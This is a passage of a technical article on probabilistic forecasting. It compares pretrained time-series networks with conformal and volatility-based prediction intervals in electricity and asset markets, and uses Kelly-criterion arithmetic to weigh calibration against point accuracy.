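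| ChronosX, fine-tuned | 13.63 | 0.057 |
| NHITS, trained on 14 neighbouring markets | 13.54 | 0.061 |

Chronos, with no training on electricity prices from this market, beat the small network that had trained on years of them. Fine-tuning improved both pretrained models. But NHITS caught up with ChronosX when it learned from 14 neighbouring markets. NHITS has about 115,000 weights, while even the small version of ChronosX has 46 million. Each result comes from a single training run, and Lettner and colleagues treat CRPS differences of less than about 0.5 as ties.

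A normalizing flow trained from scratch did worse than the 28-day benchmark, with a CRPS of at least 24 when trained on this market alone. Its calibration error was at least 0.125, even though it was trained on a proper score, like most of the other models. A proper score rewards predicting the true distribution, but a network trained on limited data, some of it from the 2022 energy crisis, may not learn that distribution.

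The test also left out forecasts of the next day's wind, sun and demand, which matter a great deal in practice. Its models used values from a week earlier instead. In the British study, removing the wind forecasts raised the forest's pinball loss by 38% and the LSTM's by 19%. Of the four models that Lettner and colleagues tested, only NHITS improved when they added data such as demand and generation. Moirai's CRPS rose from 14.2 to more than 18. With wind and demand forecasts, the specialised networks might therefore have done better against the pretrained ones.

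The study doesn't report interval coverage for either pretrained model. In a broader comparison of forecasting methods, including Bayesian networks and pretrained models, Besher and colleagues found that no method was best on every task.

For asset returns, *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) applied the usual coverage tests to TimesFM, another pretrained model. Fine-tuning made it more accurate. The fine-tuned versions passed the test for the number of misses on more assets than most of the statistical benchmarks, but so did the simplest benchmark, which estimates risk directly from past returns. The version fine-tuned to forecast one step at a time did significantly better than every other model on conditional coverage, which also requires that misses don't cluster.

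## Intervals corrected from past errors: thirteen markets and returning stress

The electricity networks learned the width of their intervals during training. Conformal prediction instead sets the width after training, using the model's errors on data it was not trained on. It works with any forecasting method, including one that gives only a single number, and does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the method in a 2005 book.

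### From past errors to an interval

Suppose a model has forecast nine daily returns. Sorted by size and ignoring their signs, its errors in percentage points were

0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.8

An 80% interval for the next return takes four steps:

1. Add one to the number of errors, which gives 10.
2. Multiply by 0.8 and round up, which gives 8.
3. Take the eighth smallest error, 1.6.
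4. Extend the interval 1.6 points either side of the new forecast.

Tomorrow's error will be the tenth. If every ordering of the ten errors is equally likely, tomorrow's is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The interval contains the return if tomorrow's error is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 8/10. This probability doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model gets wide intervals because its past errors are large.

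The number of past errors limits the coverage that the method can guarantee. A 90% interval would use the largest of the nine errors, 2.8. A 95% interval would need the tenth smallest error, but there are only nine, so only an infinitely wide interval can guarantee 95% coverage. A finite interval needs at least 19 errors at the 95% level and at least 99 at the 99% level that bank regulators use.

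The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of past errors that could have occurred. With 60 errors, the rule for a 95% interval picks the 58th smallest. If the errors are independent, the interval's true coverage varies between sets of 60 with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

### Why returns break the guarantee

Exchangeability is the assumption that every order of the data is equally likely. It holds for independent draws from a single distribution but not for daily returns, because volatility clusters. Shuffling ten years of returns would scatter the days of a crash across the decade, a sequence markets almost never produce. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* warns that a threshold set from the errors of a quiet period is too small once turbulence begins.

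A market with two states shows how large the problem can be. Suppose returns are normal with a mean of zero, and that their standard deviation is 1% on 80% of days and 3% on the other 20%. The overall variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, so a forecaster who ignores the two states would issue a 95% interval of ±1.96 × √2.6, or ±3.16 points. The table compares this interval with three others:

| Interval (percentage points) | Coverage, calm days | Coverage, turbulent days | Coverage, all days |
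|---|---|---|---|
| ±3.16, from the overall variance | 99.8% | 71% | 94% |
| ±3.47, conformal, from many past errors of both kinds | 99.9% | 75% | 95% |
| ±1.96, conformal, from calm errors only | 95% | 49% | 86% |
| ±1.96 on calm days, ±5.88 on turbulent days | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The conformal interval in the second row corrects average coverage but still covers turbulent days almost as badly as before. It is also wider than it needs to be, since the interval that follows the state extends an average of 2.74 points on either side, about a fifth less.

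The third row shows the start of a crash when the forecaster uses only recent errors. A short window of errors adapts once the turbulence has lasted a while, but in the first days it contains only errors from the calm period before the crash.

*A Gentle Introduction* proves that ordinary conformal intervals lose only a little coverage if the distribution of the data doesn't change over time and dependence fades quickly enough. Consistent with this, most conformal methods in its simulations covered close to the intended 90% of outcomes when volatility clustered but followed the same rule throughout. When the mean of a series jumped by one standard deviation at the start of the test, coverage fell to about 84%, and to 81% for a version that used only the 50 errors before the jump. These figures are averages over 300 test days, though, and average coverage is also nearly perfect in the two-state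 market.

### Widening after a miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed, doesn't need exchangeability. It adjusts the miss rate that the forecaster aims for after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − missₜ)

Here α is the forecaster's target long-run miss rate, αₜ is the rate used for today's interval, missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ from 5% to 4.525%, so the next interval uses a slightly higher quantile of the past errors. A hit raises αₜ by 0.025 percentage points, so nineteen hits cancel one miss.

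The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T days,

observed miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with αₜ₊₁ taken at t = T

The rate can't drift far. Once it falls below zero the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome can't miss, and once it rises above one the interval is empty, so the next outcome can't hit. The right-hand side therefore never exceeds

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

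in either direction. This holds for any sequence of prices, including one that an opponent chooses.

The bound shrinks slowly. With a 95% target and γ = 0.005, it is 191/T, so after 1,448 days, or nearly six years of trading, the miss rate could still be 13 points too high, which would mean 82% coverage. Reducing the bound to one point takes about 19,000 days, or 76 years of trading. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound after 1,448 days to 1.4 points but makes the interval width fluctuate much more. In practice, coverage is usually much closer to the target than the bound guarantees.

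*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of forecasts, not any particular day, month or market state. It also doesn't require the intervals to be useful. If every finite interval missed, ACI would still reach the right coverage by issuing infinite ones 95% of the time, much like the earlier forecaster who chose at random between two absurd intervals.

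Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the squared daily returns of 12 stocks, with a GARCH model as the forecaster and a target of 90%. They plotted four stocks on which a fixed rate clearly failed, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage under ACI stayed about as close to 90% as it would if misses were independent. But they measured it over windows of 500 trading days, which are too long to show a drop in coverage during a short crisis. Forty days with 70% coverage instead of 90% would lower a 500-day average by only 1.6 points.

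ACI can take weeks to react because its update depends on whether the interval missed, not by how much. Suppose turbulence begins in the two-state market when all the past errors are from calm days. After a first miss, ACI with γ = 0.005 widens the interval from ±1.96 to ±2.00 points, whether the return was −3% or −6%. A GARCH model with typical coefficients (0.05 + 0.1 × squared return + 0.85 × previous variance) would widen it to ±2.63 after a return of −3% and to ±4.16 after −6%. The correct interval is ±5.88. If the pool of past errors stays the same, the miss rate that ACI uses to set the interval takes about 25 trading days to fall from 5% to near zero, and until then the interval contains only half to three quarters of returns.

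Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, prove a version of this for quantile tracking, a close relative of ACI that directly changes the interval's width by a fixed amount after each hit or miss. If volatility jumps enough and the size of the first error reflects the new volatility, a GARCH update brings the next interval closer to the right width than quantile tracking does. The theorem covers only that first step, and it doesn't apply to a single freak return, which would make the GARCH interval too wide.

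### Wrapping a stochastic network

A Bayesian interval has the right coverage if the prior and the likelihood are right. Conformal prediction replaces those conditions with exchangeability, so it can correct a Bayesian network, a dropout network or an ensemble without changing its weights. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, describe a general recipe:

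1. Train a network that gives a set of draws or quantiles for each forecast.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly an outcome fits those draws.
3. Compute the score for each outcome in a held-out period and find the threshold q, just as for the nine errors above.
4. For a new forecast, include every outcome whose score is at most q. A numerical search finds the two ends.

The score determines how the interval can vary from day to day. In the table, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the draws, y is the outcome, and l and u are the ends of the network's own interval.

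| Score | Formula | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | \|y − m\| | m ± q |
| Z-score | \|y − m\| / s | m ± q × s |
| Interval violation | max(l − y, y − u) | l − q to u + q |

A dropout network's draws might usually have a standard deviation of 0.2 points while its errors have one of 1 point, because most of the uncertainty is market noise. If the errors are normal, the Z-score threshold for a 95% interval is 9.8, and 9.8 × 0.2 gives the correct ±1.96, so the correction makes up for the missing noise term. But on a day when the draws' standard deviation rises to 0.4 points, the interval doubles to ±3.92, which is right only if errors also double on such days. The standard deviation scaling described for the VIX has the same weakness. The residual score avoids this risk because it doesn't use the spread of the draws, but it also loses any information the spread carries about changes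 in volatility.

*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) instead corrects dropout by keeping the quantiles of the draws and searching for a level whose interval has the desired coverage on held-out data. For example, the 99% interval might be used to get 95% coverage. For daily returns there may be no such level, because even the full range of the draws can be narrower than the market noise.

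Schweizer and colleagues compared dropout, two kinds of ensemble and a quantile network on simulated waves and six real datasets, aiming for 90% coverage. When the simulated noise varied in size, raw dropout intervals covered far too few outcomes, and every score brought them up to the target. The quantile network, which learns the noise directly, gave the best intervals. When they added new waves the networks had never seen, dropout with an adaptive score reached valid coverage, but the quantile network didn't with any score. In the simulations of Djupskås and colleagues, however, dropout intervals hardly widened on unfamiliar data, so dropout evidently can't be relied on to widen them.

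The test period for the pedestrian counts included the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage on these data varied across methods, and the scores were among the worst in the study. Schweizer and colleagues conclude that no combination of network and score fully recovers when the point forecasts can't follow the change. Their finance data are monthly economic series, not asset prices.

Two papers apply similar corrections to models built for markets. *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026) widens the intervals of models that include an LSTM by an amount based on past errors, because the standard interval leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted model. Ray (2026), in *ARTEMIS*, adds an adaptive conformal layer to a neural stochastic differential equation, but the paper's main results are about how often the model predicts the right direction.

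### Average coverage in thirteen markets

*Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (Aich, Aich and Jain, 2025, since revised) provides the most thorough comparison of conformal intervals with volatility models. It covers four stock indices, three cryptocurrencies, gold, oil, natural gas and three exchange rates. Every method produced 95% intervals for the same 1,448 dates from January 2019 to May 2025.

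The forecaster is LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. For each date, Aich and colleagues trained it on 192 past returns to predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the next return. They then used the 60 most recent returns to correct the interval between them with the interval-violation score. Their version of the correction can widen the interval but not narrow it, and this restriction affected fewer than 4% of forecasts.

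These are some of the results for the S&P 500:

| Method | Coverage | Mean width (points) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, uncorrected | 83.8% | 3.16 | 9.72 |
| Trees, conformal correction | 95.2% | 5.21 | 7.12 |
| Trees, adaptive conformal inference | 94.4% | 5.22 | 6.94 |
| Quantiles of the past 252 returns | 93.2% | 5.07 | 8.67 |
| GARCH with Student-t shocks | 95.0% | 4.61 | 6.14 |
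| Filtered historical simulation | 94.7% | 4.49 | 5.99 |

The correction raised coverage from 85.5% to 95.4% on Bitcoin, from 81.0% to 94.3% on gold, and by 11 percentage points on the S&P 500. Across all thirteen series, its coverage differed from the 95% target by an average of 0.34 points, less than for any of the volatility models.

Yet the volatility models had better interval scores than the conformal method. Aich and colleagues compared the conformal method with four volatility models on each of the thirteen series. The volatility model was significantly better in 42 of the 52 comparisons, and there was no significant difference in the other ten. They tested each pair at the 5% level without adjusting for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce only two or three significant results in 52. The comparisons are not independent, however, because three of the four models use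 the same GARCH volatilities.

Part of the advantage probably comes from the forecasting models rather than from the correction. Only about five of 192 training returns lie below their 2.5% quantile, so the trees had very little data for learning when the tails widen. The GARCH model estimates only five parameters, from up to 750 returns.

Filtered historical simulation supports this explanation, because it also sets its interval width from past errors. It divides each past return's deviation from the mean by the GARCH volatility for that day. It then takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these ratios and multiplies them by tomorrow's volatility forecast. This is very close to conformal prediction with a Z-score, except that the errors come from the same data used to fit the model. Its good scores suggest that correcting intervals from past errors works well when a separate model supplies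 a good volatility forecast. Applying the conformal correction to the GARCH intervals would test this directly.

All the series share the same dates, and many dates are missing, so some returns may cover several days. Bitcoin's variance was more than twice as high after a three-day gap as after one day. None of the methods accounted for the length of the gap, although a forecaster would have known it.

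The misses were also badly timed. Outcomes for the S&P 500 fell below the lower end of the interval 49 times, when about 36 were expected. Aich and colleagues checked the lower ends with Kupiec's test, the joint test of coverage and independence, and the dynamic quantile test. The conformal method passed all three on one of the thirteen series, while filtered historical simulation passed all three on twelve.

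Cuonzo and Deliu propose correcting the two ends of the interval separately, which gives each tail its own guarantee if the data are exchangeable. Aich and colleagues also tried a one-sided correction. Judged against the miss rate achievable with 60 past errors, it passed the tests of count and independence on all thirteen series, but the dynamic quantile test on only two. The right number of losses fell below the lower bound, but their timing was partly predictable.

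### The spring of 2020

The dataset has 55 dates from February to April 2020, when the pandemic reached Western markets. A correct 95% interval would miss on two or three of them.

| Method | S&P 500 coverage | S&P 500 score | Gold coverage | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, uncorrected | 38.18% | 73.8 | 54.55% | 30.1 |
| Trees, conformal correction | 80.00% | 29.0 | 87.27% | 13.8 |
| Trees, adaptive conformal inference | 90.91% | 23.8 | 90.91% | 11.9 |
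| GARCH with Student-t shocks | 94.55% | 19.3 | 70.91% | 19.3 |
| Filtered historical simulation | 94.55% | 18.1 | 80.00% | 17.6 |

Over the 55-day episode, the conformal intervals missed 11 times on the S&P 500 and the GARCH intervals 3 times. On gold, the conformal intervals missed 7 times and the GARCH intervals 16 times, but the GARCH intervals were also narrower, averaging 4.7 points wide against 6.8 for the conformal ones. On Bitcoin, the conformal method covered 89.09% and GARCH 94.55%. Kupiec's test rejects the GARCH intervals for gold more strongly than the conformal ones for the S&P 500, with statistics of 33.5 and 15.4. A volatility model therefore doesn't guarantee coverage in a crisis either, and a single episode of this length can't establish which method is safer.

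ACI missed five times in each of the three markets, which passes Kupiec's test. Its step size was 0.05, ten times what Gibbs and Candès used. A single miss lowered the target rate from 5% to 0.25%, and at that level the interval used the largest of the 60 past errors. This widened the intervals, which averaged 14.5 points on the S&P 500 in these months, against 11.9 for the ordinary conformal correction, though ACI's score was better. Over all 1,448 dates, ACI's score was significantly worse than the ordinary correction's on two series and not significantly different on the other eleven.

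Aich and colleagues also tested a second adaptive method, which added a correction that grew after each miss, in steps that shrank over time. The steps were so small that the correction never exceeded 0.017 percentage points on any series. Over the whole period, it turned one S&P 500 miss into a hit, and in the spring of 2020 coverage was the same with and without it.

### When stress returns

When a crash follows years of calm, intervals corrected from past errors depend on which errors the forecaster still has. Han and Lin (November 2026) studied this with 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large US stocks from 2012 to 2025. They forecast the next day's price range, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the day's highest price to its lowest. Their forecaster was a linear regression on the previous day's range and the average ranges over the last 5 and 22 days. ACI, with a step size of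 0.005, set the level for 90% intervals, using the latest 250 errors.

Overall coverage was 90.0% in both groups. On the 156 days that followed a VIX close of 30 or more, it was 75.8% for the funds and 77.6% for the stocks. Those days make up 4.4% of the test, so a 14-point shortfall on them lowers overall coverage by about 0.6 points, and coverage slightly above 90% on the other days offset this. The VIX close was known before each forecast, so the forecaster could have anticipated the shortfall.

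ACI was adjusting the target miss rate throughout. With that rate fixed at 10%, coverage on the high-VIX days was 69.9% and 72.7%, so ACI closed only about 30% of the gap to 90%.

Han and Lin then kept the limit of 250 errors but changed which ones the program stored. Half the places went to the most recent errors. The other half held random samples of older errors, sorted by the level of the VIX when they occurred, with extra room for the rare high-VIX days. Each forecast used the recent errors and the older ones from the current VIX level. The table gives results for the high-VIX days only:

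| Errors used | Funds: coverage | Funds: width | Funds: score | Stocks: coverage | Stocks: width | Stocks: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 250 | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.087 | 77.6% | 0.037 | 0.106 |
| Recent, plus older errors regardless of the VIX | 77.1% | 0.027 | 0.086 | 79.2% | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| Recent, plus older errors at the same VIX level | 84.8% | 0.035 | 0.074 | 86.2% | 0.047 | 0.093 |
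| Recent, plus all older errors at the same VIX level | 90.1% | 0.042 | 0.069 | 90.9% | 0.057 | 0.088 |

Keeping errors from earlier stress widened the intervals by about 30% but improved the interval score, which penalizes width, by 16% for the funds and 13% for the stocks. Neither simply keeping old errors (second row) nor using fewer recent ones made much difference. Selecting the oldest available errors didn't match these improvements either.

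The timing of the improvement fits this explanation. When stress returned after a calm spell, less than 10% of the errors in the ordinary window of the latest 250 came from high-VIX days, compared with 34% in the new scheme. The older errors used by the new scheme had a median age of about 2,900 trading days, so in March 2020 an error of that age dated from 2008. For the funds, the score improved more than four times as much in the first five high-VIX days of an episode as it did later, when the ordinary window had begun to fill with new stress errors.

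The 61 securities all went through the same 13 episodes, so their results are not independent. The new scheme scored better in 10 of the episodes for the funds and in 9 for the stocks. Allowing for the shared dates, the 95% confidence interval for the funds' original high-VIX coverage is 63% to 87%, which shows a clear shortfall of uncertain size.

The limit of 250 errors is also artificial for daily forecasts, since a computer can easily store every error a model has made. The method in the last row of the table has no limit and reaches 90%. Han and Lin treat it as a benchmark rather than a competing method, and for the stocks its improvement in score over using the latest 250 errors isn't statistically significant. A forecaster with daily data has little reason to discard errors from periods of stress unless the model or the market has changed so much that they no longer apply.

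Dividing each error by a forecast of volatility may be a simpler remedy. Han and Lin's score is the plain size of the error, so an error of a given size counts the same in a calm week and in a crash. Scaling by volatility would let errors from calm periods inform intervals in turbulent ones. In the two-state market, it gives 95% coverage in both states even when all the past errors come from the calm state, provided the volatility forecast is right. Adding the VIX to the regression didn't help, but that changed only the centre of the interval. In *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, Lai and Raskutti (2026) instead give more weight to past errors from conditions similar to today's, while still adjusting the target rate after each outcome. This method can use only the errors that the forecaster has kept.

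### What carries over to networks

Neither study used a neural network. Aich and colleagues forecast with decision trees, and Han and Lin with a linear regression with four coefficients. The rank argument and the long-run bound of ACI apply to any forecaster, so a neural network with intervals corrected in this way should also come close to its stated coverage over several years. It should have the same weakness in stressed markets if its errors grow with volatility and its corrections come mostly from calm days.

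Cho and Matteson found that intervals from three pretrained networks, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, often had nearly the right coverage on average but alternated between too much and too little over shorter periods. For daily bicycle rentals, 80% intervals covered less than 60% of outcomes in some stretches of 100 forecasts, mostly in summer, when demand and errors were highest.

Conformal corrections could make this worse. On one of Cho and Matteson's four datasets, the typical gap between local and stated coverage, for forecasts up to four steps ahead, was:

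| Network | Own intervals | With ACI | With a GARCH correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 7.9 points | 10.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Moirai | 8.3 points | 10.5 points | 5.1 points |
| TimesFM | 7.3 points | 10.8 points | 4.5 points |

The GARCH correction divides each error by the network's predicted spread, forecasts the volatility of these ratios, and multiplies the next interval by the result. It keeps what the network has learned about changing uncertainty and corrects the rest. Three other conformal methods also did worse than the networks' own intervals on this dataset.

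The 42-to-0 result may not hold for neural networks. A network that learns volatility better than the trees could from 192 days of returns might narrow or close the gap. Testing this would require applying the same correction to a network and a GARCH model and comparing their interval scores on the same dates, with coverage reported separately for high-VIX days.

Old errors may also be less useful for a network than for a regression. Han and Lin re-estimated four coefficients every day, which probably changed little from year to year, so an error from 2008 was still informative about the model's errors in 2020. Retraining a network can change its forecasts much more. Running the retrained network on the days of an old crisis would give errors for the current weights, but if it had been trained on those days, the errors would be too small and the intervals too narrow.

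## Whether calibration is worth more than point accuracy

A forecast can have the wrong mean or the wrong standard deviation. Suppose one forecaster of daily returns predicts the mean a little better than the long-run average does but states the wrong standard deviation, while another always predicts the long-run average but states the right standard deviation every day. Calibration is worth more than point accuracy for a given decision if relying on the second forecaster gives better results.

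### What there is to forecast

A model that explains 1% of the variance of returns lowers the RMSE by only 0.5%, since the RMSE scales by √0.99. Even 1% is ambitious. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu reported in 2020 that their best networks explained about 0.4% of the variance of individual US stocks' monthly returns. None of Sitaula and Opitz's networks beat the naive forecast for the S&P 500.

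Expected volatility can rise sixfold in about a month. The VIX closed at 13.7 on 14 February 2020 and at 82.7 on 16 March. A forecaster who kept February's interval width in March would have made a far larger error than one who ignored a 1% improvement in the mean forecast.

### The position that maximises growth

How much an error costs depends on how the forecast is used. An investor who expects a gain has to choose what fraction f of their wealth to put into the asset. Under the Kelly criterion, from John Kelly's 1956 paper, the investor chooses f to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, as Thorp (1997) explains in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. Over repeated investments, this gives the fastest long-run growth.

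Let r be the asset's return above the interest on cash, with mean μ and variance σ². A day's investment multiplies wealth by 1 + fr. For small x, log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, so the expected growth is roughly

growth = fμ − ½ f²σ²

The first term rises in proportion to the position, but the second rises with its square. Setting the slope, μ − fσ², to zero gives

f* = μ / σ², with growth μ² / (2σ²)

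Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, calculate the Kelly position for US shares from 1926 to 2001, when shares returned 10.2% a year with a standard deviation of 20.3% and Treasury bills returned 3.9%. The position is 0.063 / 0.203² = 1.53 times the investor's wealth, so the investor borrows about half their wealth to buy more shares. Expected growth is 4.8 percentage points a year above the bill rate.

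Now suppose that the investor uses a wrong mean m or a wrong standard deviation s. The position is then c times the correct one, where

c = (m/μ) × (σ/s)²

and the formula for growth becomes

growth = [1 − (c − 1)²] × μ² / (2σ²)

All the growth above cash is gone at c = 2. An investor reaches that point by overstating the mean by 100%, or by understating volatility by only 29%, because 1/0.71² is about 2. The table shows the share of the maximum growth that remains:

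| Stated value / true value | Growth left, error in volatility | Growth left, error in mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −800% | 75% |
| 0.71 | 0% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 96% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 87% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 75% |
| 2 | 44% | 0% |

Under Kelly sizing, estimating volatility at half its true value leads to heavy losses, while estimating it at double still achieves 44% of the optimal growth rate. A forecaster who is unsure how wide the forecast distribution should be should therefore err on the wide side. If the VIX was right on both dates in February and March 2020, and the expected return was unchanged, the correct position on the March date was less than 3% of the February one.

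Ziemba and MacLean also simulated 3,000 investors over 40 years with different positions in US shares. They did not present the positions as forecasting errors, but each one is what an investor would choose after misjudging volatility by a certain amount:

| Position / Kelly position | Equivalent error in volatility | Ended below starting wealth | Ended above ten times starting wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
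| 0.52 | 39% too high | 0.1% | 76% |
| 0.78 | 13% too high | 1.5% | 76% |
| 1.05 | 2% too low | 7% | 70% |
| 1.31 | 13% too low | 20% | 60% |
| 1.57 | 20% too low | 38% | 46% |

Simulated investors who understated volatility by 13% lost money about thirteen times as often as those who overstated it by 13%. The investors adjusted their positions only once a year, so one bad year could ruin those who had borrowed heavily.

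Kelly betting is risky even when the probabilities are correct. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016), simulated gamblers made 700 bets, each with a known advantage of 14%. Of 1,000 gamblers who bet the Kelly amount, 130 finished with no profit, and the unluckiest lost 98% of their money. When the gamblers bet half the Kelly amount, 46 finished with no profit.

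Many investors bet half the Kelly amount for this reason, although doing so gives up a quarter of the growth. Half-Kelly betting also makes calibration less critical, since an investor can understate volatility by 50% before losing all the growth, compared with 29% for a full-Kelly investor.

### Loss limits, margin and capital

Some decisions depend almost entirely on the width of the forecast distribution. Suppose a trader is allowed to lose more than $1 million on at most 1% of days. If daily returns are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the 1% quantile is −2.33%, and the largest allowed position is $43 million. A trader who wrongly believes the standard deviation is 0.5% will hold $86 million and lose more than $1 million on 12% of days. If the trader has the standard deviation right but wrongly expects a mean daily return of 0.04%, which is large for a share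 index, losses of that size occur on only 1.1% of days.

Margin is the deposit that a broker requires from a trader who uses borrowed money. If the position is ten times the deposit, a 10% fall in the price wipes out the deposit. If daily returns are independent with a standard deviation of 1%, the chance that the price is down at least 10% after ten days is about 0.1%. With a standard deviation of 3%, the chance is about 15%. After such a fall, the broker will have closed the position, even if the trader was right that the price would eventually rise.

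Overstating or understating volatility is expensive for a bank. If it overstates volatility by 20%, it has to hold 20% more capital. Understating it by 20% would produce about eight exceptions a year in the Basel backtest, and the higher multiplier would cancel the capital saving.

Option prices also depend mainly on the width of the distribution of future share prices. In the standard Black-Scholes model, the share's expected return doesn't enter the option's price, and the price of an option to buy at about today's share price is nearly proportional to volatility.

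### Means are harder to estimate

The growth formula treats a 50% error in the mean and a 50% error in volatility as equally likely, but in practice, errors in the mean are far larger. Jacquier (2013) explains in slides on forecasting long-term returns that only a longer history makes the estimated mean more precise, while more frequent data can improve the volatility estimate. Ten years of prices give the same average return whether they are recorded daily or yearly, because the average depends only on the first and last prices. But the daily data contain 2,500 observations of how far prices move.

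The cost to a Kelly investor is simple to work out. If the investor estimates the mean from T years of returns and knows the variance, the expected growth is

μ² / (2σ²) − 1 / (2T)

For US shares, expected growth above cash is 4.8% − 50%/T, where T is the number of years of data. The investor therefore needs more than ten years of data before expecting to do better than cash. With one year of data, errors in the estimated mean reduce growth by 50 percentage points. Errors in a variance estimated from 250 daily returns reduce it by about 0.04 points if returns are normal, and perhaps 0.15 with typical fat tails.

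These figures are based on constant volatility. If volatility triples, the previous year's estimate is wrong by far more than its sampling error, and a position based on it is nine times too large. The main risk with volatility is that the forecaster misses a change, whereas the mean is uncertain even if it never changes.

Good volatility estimates also help estimate the mean return. Merton (1980) concluded in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* that estimators based on past returns should adjust for changes in variance. The adjustment gives calm days more weight because their returns contain less noise. In the earlier market, with a standard deviation of 1% on 80% of days and 3% on the rest, an unweighted average would need 2.1 times as much data to estimate a constant mean as precisely as a correctly weighted one.

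### Choosing between similar assets

The best-known evidence for point accuracy comes from portfolio choice. *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice* (Chopra and Ziemba, 1993) changed the inputs used to choose an optimal portfolio from ten randomly selected Dow Jones stocks. It measured the loss as the certain return an investor would give up to avoid the error. Errors in means were over ten times as damaging as errors in variances. Ziemba and MacLean put the usual ratio of damage from errors in means, variances and covariances at about 20:2:1, and at 100:3:1 for investors who maximise the logarithm of wealth.

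This result differs from the growth formula's because Chopra and Ziemba's investor chooses among ten assets, many of which are close substitutes. With a single asset, the position is the mean divided by the variance, so a small percentage error in the mean does as much harm as an equal percentage error in the variance.

Two stocks are enough to show the effect. Let both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.8. An investor who maximises growth and must put all their wealth into the two stocks should hold half in each. Suppose that the investor misjudges one input for the first stock by 10%:

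| Error | Share in the first stock | Growth lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 8.8% instead of 8% | 100% | 0.20 points |
| Variance 10% too high | 40% | 0.008 points |

The error in the mean costs 25 times as much because the stocks are so similar that a small apparent advantage makes the investor abandon one of them. Chopra and Ziemba's result is therefore strong evidence about choosing between shares, but is of little use in deciding how much to invest in one market, where there are no substitutes to choose between.

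Better estimates of the mean would be valuable in this task, but they are hard to get. *1/N* (2006) tested fourteen models of optimal portfolio choice on seven datasets. None consistently beat dividing the money equally among the assets, because estimation error outweighed the gain from optimal diversification.

### A small edge can be worth a lot

The reduction in RMSE is a poor guide to the value of a point forecast. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson argued in 2008 that investors should compare a forecast's R², the share of variance it explains, with the squared Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns.

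If volatility is constant and a model explains a small share R² of the variance, adjusting the position to each forecast multiplies the Kelly investor's growth by about

1 + R² / (Sharpe ratio)²

For the US shares in the example, the squared daily Sharpe ratio is 0.00038. A model that really explained 1% of the variance of daily returns would multiply growth by 27, even though it would lower RMSE by only 0.5%.

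Suppose a market has calm and turbulent days with the same mean return. The wealth of an investor who knows each day's state grows 2.1 times as fast as that of an investor who holds the best fixed position. A point forecast with a daily R² of about 0.04% would be worth as much as knowing the volatility, and it would lower the RMSE by only 0.02%. Such a small improvement is almost impossible to confirm with a few years of data.

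Trading costs limit the value of the point forecast. To exploit an R² of 1% with a new, independent forecast each day, the Kelly investor would have to trade nearly nine times their wealth every day. A cost of 0.06% of the value traded would use up the whole gain, although smaller positions could still make a profit. Volatility changes more slowly than these daily forecasts, so adjusting to it takes much less trading.

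An interval of ±2% around a zero return above cash may be perfectly calibrated and still give an investor no reason to buy or sell. When the expected return above cash is zero, the Kelly position is also zero, however accurate the volatility forecast.

### Which decisions need which forecast

| Decision | Rule | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to make one small trade of fixed size | Trade if the expected gain exceeds the cost | Mean |
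| Which of several similar shares to buy | Compare expected returns | Means |
| When to charge and discharge a battery | Buy in the cheapest hours, sell in the dearest | Order of expected prices |
| How much to invest in one asset | μ / σ² | Both |
| Largest position under a loss limit | Limit divided by the size of a rare loss | Lower tail |
| Capital and margin | Cover all but rare losses | Lower tail |
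| Price of an option | Depends on volatility | Width |

A trader who makes many small trades of equal size, and can easily absorb any loss, needs only the mean of the forecast distribution. The trader also needs the distribution's width once the trades are large enough to threaten their capital.

The relative value of calibration and point accuracy also depends on how forecastable the mean and the spread are. In the German electricity auction, good networks have about 60% less absolute error than the naive forecast, and a battery owner profits directly from that accuracy. In blackjack, a card counter's edge varies between about −5% and +10% as the deck changes, while the spread of outcomes hardly changes, so almost all the gain comes from a better estimate of the mean. For daily share prices, the spread is easier to forecast than the mean, so most of the gain comes from forecasting the spread.

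### Trading on a network's confidence

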